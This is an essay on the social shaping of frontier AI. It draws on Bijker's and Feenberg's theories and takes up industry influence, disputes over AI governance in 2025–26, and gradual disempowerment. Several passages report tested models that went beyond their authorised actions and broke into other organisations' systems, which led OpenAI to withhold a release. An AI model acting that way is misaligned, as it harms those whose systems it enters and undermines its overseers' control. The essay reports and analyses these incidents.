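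Bijker's general objection to explanations of this sort is that theories starting from interests, classes or power take for granted what they ought to explain. He says that asking whether General Electric or the utilities had more power in the dispute over the fluorescent lamp would beg the question, because the distribution of power emerged together with the lamp. This is a good argument against a historian who infers power from who won, but not against one who can describe an advantage that existed before the dispute, for example by showing how much of a company's trade depended on the other side.

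A related objection is that structures are social constructions too. Patent law, the electricity industry and Victorian propriety grew out of people's dealings with one another, so a constructivist can ask why they should count as causes when the bicycle does not. Bijker describes modern society as a "seamless web" in which technology and society develop together.

Klein and Kleinman accept this, but answer that a researcher can still stop the process at a particular moment and ask, at least tentatively, what is affecting what. A researcher who refuses to separate a technology from its context cannot use one to explain the other. Bijker does much the same in practice. In 1990 he accepted that analysts need to treat part of the web as a stable background, and in his lamp study he held General Electric fixed to explain the lamp. The two sides therefore disagree less about method than about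 which things to hold fixed. The drawback of Klein and Kleinman's choice is that a researcher who always treats the industry as given will miss the cases in which a product changes it.

Prell's study of the youth information system in Troy shows what the frame concept can hide. The project began in 1999, after the city had closed its Youth Bureau, when a City Hall official asked two professors at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute whether a computer system could help local youth organisations coordinate their work. When the professors looked for money, one foundation wanted to see a prototype before it would pay. 3Com, a maker of network equipment, required applicants to name a community need for its equipment, and the project took the name Connected Kids to emphasise networking. In 2001 the National Science Foundation awarded the project $900,000 over three years.

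Bijker's concept of a frame covers these grants along with everybody's goals, values and methods, and Prell found it too broad for that reason. Access to resources had put certain people in charge and steered the project, and listing everything in the frame made that harder to see. She noticed it by listening to what the participants said about resources, so the rule to follow the actors served her better than the concept Bijker had added to deal with structure. Prell studied one local project, but Bijker had designed the frame for cases like it.

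### Studies of how people use technology

Leonardi and Barley (2010), in *What's Under Construction Here?*, reviewed constructivist research on how organisations adopt and use computer systems. They credit studies of design, including Bijker's, with attending to politics, but say that studies of use mostly assume that users decide what a system will do for them and avoid discussing the role of powerful actors.

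Leonardi and Barley give three reasons. These researchers usually arrive after an organisation has bought the system, so they do not see who chose it or what the alternatives were. They concentrate on what happens between people in the workplace, which makes institutions such as a profession's privileges hard to see. And they are more interested in change than in what stays the same. Barley's earlier work on hospitals illustrates what a focus on change can miss. Computerised imaging greatly changed the relations between radiologists and the technologists who operated the machines, but radiologists kept their dominant position.

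Leonardi and Barley think constructivists have shown well enough that technology does not determine how people organise their work. They ask why people still use technologies in such similar ways. Part of their answer is that the amount of variety depends on the level one looks at. Individuals use different features of an online meeting program, but many companies use such programs for the same purpose, to run a workforce spread over several locations. Professional associations, consultants, the technical press and firms on which others depend may all help spread a standard use. Leonardi and Barley found almost no research on how power affects this process.

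### Domination built into technical standards

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg offers an explanation of this similarity in *Critical Constructivism*. He draws on SCOT, Marx and the Frankfurt School, a group of twentieth-century social theorists. He agrees with SCOT that no technology had to take the form it did. He also observes that factories in capitalist and communist countries developed similar systems of control, and that engineers usually have rational grounds for their choices. These observations seem to conflict, since similar results in different societies suggest that the technology itself requires control from above.

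Feenberg's solution is that the Soviet Union took over machines and management methods from the West, and the habits of control came with them. Those habits began with factory owners who needed to get work out of employees with no stake in the business, so they introduced machines that reduced the need for skill and set the pace of work. Noble's history of machine tools is one of Feenberg's sources for this.

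Managers could choose such machines because they had what Feenberg calls operational autonomy, the freedom to make technical decisions without consulting the people affected. A manager has to meet a financial target or be penalised in the market, so she may make these choices without being greedy or disliking workers. When choosing among designs that meet the target, she can ignore harm to workers or neighbours unless the law or public pressure stops her. Each choice may be efficient by the usual measures, and together they keep managers in control.

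People then stop noticing the values behind such choices. Feenberg uses the term "technical code" for the point where social demands and technical requirements meet in a design. Engineers learn the result as ordinary good practice. This also happens when the public wins a dispute. Many rules that companies once adopted under pressure from environmental campaigners are now standard procedure, and few people remember the campaigns.

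Feenberg's account goes further than Bijker's, which explains how a group comes to share assumptions but says less about why groups in rival firms or hostile countries share them, or who benefits. Feenberg also allows for change. A public can bring a complaint to experts, who translate it into specifications, and the best results combine aims that seemed opposed. His example is the electric car, which suits both environmentalists and commuters.

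Feenberg's argument is weakest in its evidence. His essay defends his position only in outline, and he does not show in detail that a different design would have been as efficient under different management. The Soviet case also has another possible explanation, that Soviet leaders wanted control from above for their own reasons and chose the machines accordingly. His example of the internet is easier to check. A decentralised network existed before a few large companies dominated it and before they built a business on collecting personal data for advertising.

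### Whether rival developers share a frame

Leading AI companies compete hard, and their models take the same basic form. To see whether the companies also share a frame, one can compare their tests, methods and goals, which are among the things Bijker includes in a frame.

When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, they reported scores on several of the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. These included GPQA, on graduate-level science; AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students; and SWE-bench Verified, on repairing faults in software. A company that wanted its model to be good at something else would have had a harder time proving it to customers.

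The companies draw their methods from a shared pool. Eight Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all their models, in 2017, and all eight had left Google by 2023. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Ideas also spread quickly when nobody changes jobs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and within six months Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had released models that did something similar.

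Frontier AI developers agree on which problems count as failures, such as invented facts, slow answers or high cost, and compete to correct them. This fits Bijker's description of a field with one dominant frame.

### Industry money and the research agenda

Companies also have a strong influence on academic work, which might otherwise be expected to explore what they neglect. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. They also found that since 2020 companies, alone or with universities, had produced 91 per cent of the leading results on the benchmarks studied.

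In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos asked whether this narrows the subject, using the text of published papers to measure the variety of topics. They found that variety had stopped growing in the preceding years, and that papers with company authors covered a narrower range than papers from universities but had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needed a lot of data and computing, and did less work on other methods, on health, and on the social and ethical effects of AI.

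This study predates ChatGPT, and it cannot separate the companies' influence from deep learning's success. Deep learning produced better results on many tasks, so researchers had good reason to move towards it without any company's encouragement. But what counts as a better result depends on the datasets used for testing. Bernard Koch and colleagues found in 2021 that twelve institutions had introduced the datasets used in more than half of the cases recorded on Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark results.

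For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and noted how each justified its research. Nearly all cited performance, and most cited qualities such as efficiency and novelty. Only 15 connected the project to a need in society, and one discussed possible harm. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent in 2018 and 2019. Feenberg's argument applies well here because performance and efficiency look neutral, and a researcher can pursue them for a whole career without asking who chose the tasks.

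The link with funding is harder to prove. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's support for research but did not show that the money had changed anybody's findings. A professor may take a grant for work she would have done anyway, or she may have learned which proposals get grants.

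### How much the models differ

If competing companies share a frame, their models should resemble one another in ways that nobody planned. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Some of the agreement must come from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. But the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

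Liwei Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were variations on two metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver. Companies train on much of the same public text, and some train on the output of other companies' models, so the resemblance need not come from shared goals. Whatever the cause, a customer who switches developers to get a different kind of answer may not get one.

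The companies also have real differences. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. When OpenAI asked the models factual questions without web search, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered far more often and made more mistakes. The companies had evidently taken different views of what a model should do when it is unsure, and a doctor and a novelist might disagree about that too.

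Developers differ most in what they release. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to state the model's size or describe its training data, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek published the trained parameters of its R1 model in January 2025, along with a paper on how it had trained the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, also publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models. These choices affect who can take part in design. An outside researcher can check what went into OLMo, or retrain it on different text, but can only send questions to GPT-4.

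Even so, the difference has as much to do with business as with beliefs about what a model is for. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open release in July 2024 and pointed out that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. OpenAI moved the other way in August 2025 and published two open-weight models, its first open language models since 2019. Companies can change their release policy while keeping the same methods and benchmarks, and most of the open models are transformers trained to be helpful assistants.

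Some developers have tried other designs. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, combined the transformer with a different kind of network to handle long documents more cheaply. In 2025 Google demonstrated a model that drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it, rather than writing word by word. In Bijker's terms these are conventional innovations, because their makers offered them as faster or cheaper ways to do what existing models did.

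A group that saw a different problem would be a better sign of a competing frame. For many teachers, the trouble with chatbots was that pupils got correct answers without doing any work. Between April and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each introduced a mode that leads a student through a problem with questions and hints. OpenAI said it had worked with teachers on its version. This is close to the translation Feenberg describes, in which a complaint from outside becomes a specification. But the three companies arrived at nearly the same solution within about four months, and all made it optional, so a student who only wants the answer can go back to the ordinary chatbot.

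## Who can make frontier developers change course

Teachers who complained about chatbots got a study mode, but the companies decided how it would work and let students switch it off. It is easy to conclude from cases like this that "society shapes AI" only means that a narrow elite does. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- Only a few people take the design decisions.
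- Those people's preferences explain what they build and release.
- Nobody else could have changed the result.

One of these can be true without the others. For example, only a few managers decided the design of the fluorescent lamp, but the lamp makers among them did not get the product they first wanted to sell.

Recent disputes over frontier AI allow a similar test. For each one, the useful questions are who pressured a developer, what they could withhold or impose, what changed, and who made the final decision. A developer may change the model, its release, the terms for using it, or only the pace of work, and it may concede on one of these but not the others.

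The method is biased towards finding that outsiders matter, because a dispute becomes visible only when somebody objects. Winner worried about decisions that never reach an agenda, and those produce no news stories. So these cases are enough to refute the claim that outsiders are powerless, but not to estimate how often outsiders succeed.

### A letter from more than a thousand employees

Frontier developers need their researchers, and competitors would gladly hire them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board reinstated him within a week.

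In July 2026, employees of several companies acted together, but without any such threat. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signers from frontier developers, and others signed later. They wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control the resulting systems. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

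The signatories did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they also held quite different views about what they were signing. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to responding in a panic during a crisis.

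The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Since some of the signers run the companies, "pressure from staff" is an odd description. They asked the government, not their employers, for something that no employer could provide alone.

The immediate response to the letter was limited to statements, and no company announced a change to a model, a release or its terms. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work, Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement, and Meta declined to comment. Altman said that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adjust.

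The letter bears on the claim about preferences. If research leaders at several companies want an option to slow down that they say they lack, their wishes alone cannot explain the current pace. But signing required little of them. A chief executive who asks the government to make slowing down possible has not promised to slow down, and may still prefer racing to falling behind.

### The limits on Claude's military use

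The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, went much further than letters. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

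In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or compel it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law on essential industrial supplies. The court later noted that these threats implied Anthropic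 was both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models the same day, and the Treasury and several other departments followed within a week. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, sent him revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

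Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The law at issue in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin added that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

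The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, because the other law is broader. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system, and that the majority held a supplier need not intend harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence the majority found sufficient: Claude had refused some researchers' requests at one agency, and the government said Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

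The two courts interpreted the same events differently. Lin found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency that had encountered refusals, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation. The Washington majority held that a refused contract term had prompted the exclusion and that the company's public advocacy had played no part.

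Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, but the government needed only one win to keep Anthropic out of the department's contracts, and the narrower designation still lets it do so (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

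The department had already been moving away from Anthropic, and its officials expected to have all classified AI work off the company's models by October (Brandi Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the military was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, a figure that no court has assessed. The exclusion did not ruin the company, which raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record.

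So the state made Anthropic give up most of its limits, and later changed who supplied the military. It did not get the two terms it wanted most, and it never used the law that might have compelled Anthropic to accept them. The department could buy from other developers, and Anthropic had enough other customers to survive without the department's business. The government still had some need for Anthropic, though. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA started using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, while the designations were in force.

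The department's replacement suppliers also limit how their technology is used. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles OpenAI published in July, which exclude mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Anthropic had insisted on similar limits. Published principles are not a contract, and the companies may have agreed to different ways of interpreting and enforcing them. But if the wording means what it appears to mean, the government objected less to the limits than to a supplier that would not give the customer the final say.

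The way the parties negotiated best supports the claim that few people decide. Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts by email for three months. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity only after the two sides had fallen out, and dozens of organisations and former officials joined them. The Americans whom the military might have watched had no part in the talks. Congress had written the surveillance laws, which Amodei complained were out of date.

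The appeals court's reading may also affect other developers. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*, the government might use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. A developer that wants military customers now knows that refusing a contract term could lead to a similar designation.

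### Laws, and a promise at the White House

Governments can impose terms on companies without being their customers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which took effect a year earlier. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

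The rules require developers to document their models and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed a voluntary code in 2025 on how to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. All of them remained bound by the law.

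These duties affect what a company must know and disclose about a model more than how it designs one. The power to order a model withdrawn is much stronger, but fines and withdrawal orders require long investigations, and companies can challenge them in court. The enforcement powers are only months old, so the best evidence of their effect is still what developers did in anticipation of them.

Governments have sometimes got developers to change a model's behaviour within days. Around New Year 2026, people used xAI's Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases of children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. A few days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

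Many of the people whose pictures had been altered were not xAI's customers, but they still got the company to act because the images were public, the harm was easy to understand, and officials in several countries could block the service or investigate it. xAI could also respond by adding a restriction to an existing product, which is cheaper than training a new model. A person harmed by a model's less visible behaviour would find it harder to build the same coalition.

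In the United States, most of the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and Illinois legislators took up the subject in SB 315. At the federal level, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Companies that keep the promise will be easier to inspect, but each still decides what to do about an auditor's findings.

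### Land, water and electricity

Residents near a planned data centre control things that the builder needs, such as permits, water and the support of elected councillors, though they rarely have an opinion about the models that will run in it. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data-centre projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

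In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against bringing a large data centre called Project Blue into the city, after residents packed public meetings to object to its use of water and electricity. The developer kept the site, which lies outside the city limits, replaced the planned water-based cooling with a system that uses much less water, and arranged to buy electricity from the local utility. The residents' opposition changed how the data centre would be cooled but did not stop the project.

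A state has more control than a city, because a company can move a building across a city boundary more easily than it can find another large grid. Texas, which has some of the largest planned data centres in the country, adopted a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency, and it has also paused grid approvals for data centres. A pause like this can delay even the best-funded projects. But it affects the pace and location of computing, and companies can avoid part of it by generating their own power. In Memphis, xAI ran its supercomputer partly on gas turbines it brought to the site, despite objections from people living nearby.

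Local opposition to data centres is one of the few ways that people with no connection to the industry can influence frontier developers. They can make computing capacity slower and more expensive to build, but they cannot decide which models it trains, since a data centre they have approved is just as useful for one design as for another.

### Customers who wanted an old model back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some had come to treat the old one as a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers and promised to give notice before removing it again.

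OpenAI gave that notice in January 2026 and withdrew the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, it said, only 0.1 per cent of users chose the model on a given day. Some of these users protested again, without success. Paying customers had more influence than Williams and Edge's veto suggests, because they had got back a product that the company had stopped offering. But their influence lasted only about as long as there were many of them. Since the company had not published the model's parameters, they could not run it elsewhere.

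### Competitors and the pace of work

Competitors put pressure on a developer without asking for anything. In earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause the development of a more capable model if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while others raced ahead.

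Anthropic's founders had written the pledge, and they gave it up because of what other companies were doing. This looks like strong evidence against explaining AI by its makers' preferences. But nobody outside Anthropic demanded the change, and the company judged for itself how large a lead it would need before it could stop. Competition is also a convenient explanation for a decision with commercial advantages.

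The company's later conduct helps to test the excuse. In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman said OpenAI would match that, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

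On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called this a large concession because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it was meant to hold the company to a higher standard of safety.

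According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic wants to use the delay to better protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve the methods that keep the model's behaviour in line with human values. It has moved dozens of employees to this work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

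So a leading company could slow down by itself, at least for six weeks, in the same year it had said that binding itself alone made little sense. The two positions are compatible, since a company may accept a short delay but refuse an open-ended pause. Still, the delay shows that competition leaves its leaders some room to choose, and how they use that room depends on their preferences.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although a single day's price reflects many things. A few weeks earlier, the research organisation METR, whose staff Anthropic had allowed to review internal data, had estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. At that speed, giving up six weeks sacrifices more progress than it would have in 2025 and gives competitors a better chance to catch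 up.

Amodei still rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants governments to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved accordingly. For now, only his own company, Anthropic, decides whether it has met that condition.

### A release that OpenAI stopped itself

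OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, without any outside order to withhold it. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do during the tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

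The researchers' influence came from test results that only people with access to the unreleased model could have produced. A public campaign against GPT-6.1 Astra would have had nothing specific to object to. Unlike the signers of the July letter, these employees were arguing about one model, and a manager could not easily dismiss their results. This is the clearest case of staff getting a release stopped, and they did it through the ordinary channels of their jobs.

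But they did this while OpenAI was already under scrutiny. In July, its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and the company had spent the summer answering for it. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests. By September, a bad release would have damaged OpenAI's standing with regulators and customers far more than it would have a year earlier. It is impossible to say how much this mattered compared with the test results, since both favoured the same decision. OpenAI's management still made the final decision, and could decide differently about the next model.

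### The industry's part in writing the rules

If the companies write the laws meant to constrain them, those laws are weak evidence that outsiders can make them change course. Companies have tried to influence AI law by lobbying, spending money on campaigns and supplying expertise, with mixed results.

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and the final AI Act did not treat them that way. Later that year, the French and German governments resisted binding rules for such models. Each country had a promising developer to protect, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The EU still adopted binding rules, which place the heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models.

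California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to undergo annual independent compliance audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, contains neither requirement. In October 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in support of "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. The company now supported two main elements of a bill it had helped defeat, after a summer in which its own agents had broken into another company.

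New York's legislature passed a strict version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's law and reduced the maximum fine to $3 million. Technology companies and investors had lobbied for changes like these.

Much of the AI industry also supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued against the ban in The New York Times. Since then, both sides have spent heavily on elections. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million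 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger rules.

People also move between the government and the companies. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence. Someone who has worked at the top of the department knows whom to call, which a resident of Tucson or an illustrator whose pictures are in a training set usually does not. This is an example of one of Klein and Kleinman's rules of access. There is nothing improper about such moves, and a company that sells to the military needs staff who understand it.

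An old worry is that large firms support regulation because it burdens smaller competitors more. An audit, like training a model, costs much the same whether a company has a hundred customers or a hundred million. The American state laws largely avoid this problem by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A more serious concern is that companies influence which questions the laws address. They have proposed tests, audits, embedded evaluators and shutdown controls, all on the assumption that they will keep building more capable models and that the task is to do so safely. Legislators who rely on the companies' expertise are less likely to start from a different assumption.

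Officials still act against the companies' wishes. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, less than a month after the company wrote to Newsom. OpenAI called the suit unfair.

### A verdict on each claim

The table puts the cases side by side.

| Case | Who pressed | Lever | What changed | Who had the last word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Employees, including research leaders | A public statement | Companies' public positions | Governments and company heads |
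| Claude's military terms, 2025–26 | US Defense Department | Contracts, and a bar on its contractors' use of Claude | Terms of use, then the supplier | The department over its own purchases, with a rehearing request pending in late November |
| EU rules, 2025–26 | European Commission | Fines and withdrawal from the market | Documentation and safety procedures | The Commission, subject to the courts |
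| Grok's images, 2026 | Several governments, after public outrage | Blocking and investigations | What the model will produce | xAI, with regulators able to go further |
| White House accord, 2026 | US president | None in law | Promises of controls and audits | The companies |
| Data centres, 2025–26 | Residents, Tucson, Texas | Permits, water and the grid | Location, cooling and pace | Local and state authorities, within their borders |
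| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | Paying users | Complaints and cancelled subscriptions | Availability, for about six months | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Competitors | The risk of falling behind | Company policy on pace | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Its own management | Control of the training run | Pace, by at least six weeks | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Test results | Release | OpenAI |

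The claim that only a few people make the design decisions is largely true. Outsiders could set conditions, but in every case that affected a model or its release, a company's managers chose how to respond. Employees had real influence at OpenAI, and the two exercises in which companies asked the public for principles gave slightly more people a say. Open projects such as BigScience involve more people in design decisions, but they are not at the frontier.

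These people's preferences do not always explain the outcome. Anthropic wanted to keep both its limits and its military customer, and could not. OpenAI wanted to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 and had to wait until the following February. Preferences best explain what a company does with the choices still open to it, as with Anthropic's delay. Companies have more choice than executives suggest when they blame competition, but less than the executives' critics suggest when they describe AI as the personal project of a few billionaires.

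Outsiders have changed some outcomes, so the claim that nobody else could have done so is also false. They succeeded when they controlled something the developer needed, such as a market, a large contract, a grid connection or a subscription, and could see what they were objecting to. They changed terms, locations, availability, particular outputs and sometimes the pace. None of them got a developer to build a different kind of model or prevented one from training a more capable model.

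Most of those with such leverage were themselves powerful. A defence secretary, a European commissioner and a rival chief executive are outsiders to a company, but they are not ordinary members of the public. Tucson's residents and GPT-4o's subscribers come closest to being that, and both got part of what they wanted for a while. The cases offer little evidence that people with neither a vote in the right place nor an account to cancel can change a company's course, unless a government takes up their complaint, as several did over Grok.

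## Disempowerment by machines or by the people who control them

Tucson's residents could press a city council that needed their votes, and ChatGPT's subscribers could stop paying a company that needed their money. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this kind of influence ultimately depends on companies and governments needing people's work. If AI systems could do that work instead, people might keep their votes and subscriptions but have little influence through them.

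Gradual disempowerment means that people would lose influence step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power. Some researchers who share this worry about AI disagree about who would be left in charge. If it would be a few company heads and officials, the main danger is the people who control the machines, as one would expect from the structural critique of SCOT.

### Institutions that need people

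Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because the systems run on human labour and thought. This unintended influence is easy to underrate, since no society has ever been without it.

In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. So people do most of the producing and most of the buying. A company that wants customers needs someone to pay wages, even if it would prefer that other employers pay them.

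A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even an autocrat who never holds an election needs police officers who will obey him, so he can't treat their families too badly. Ideologies have also depended on people. One that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. If AI systems wrote and spread most of what people read, a harmful ideology could persist even after ruining its followers.

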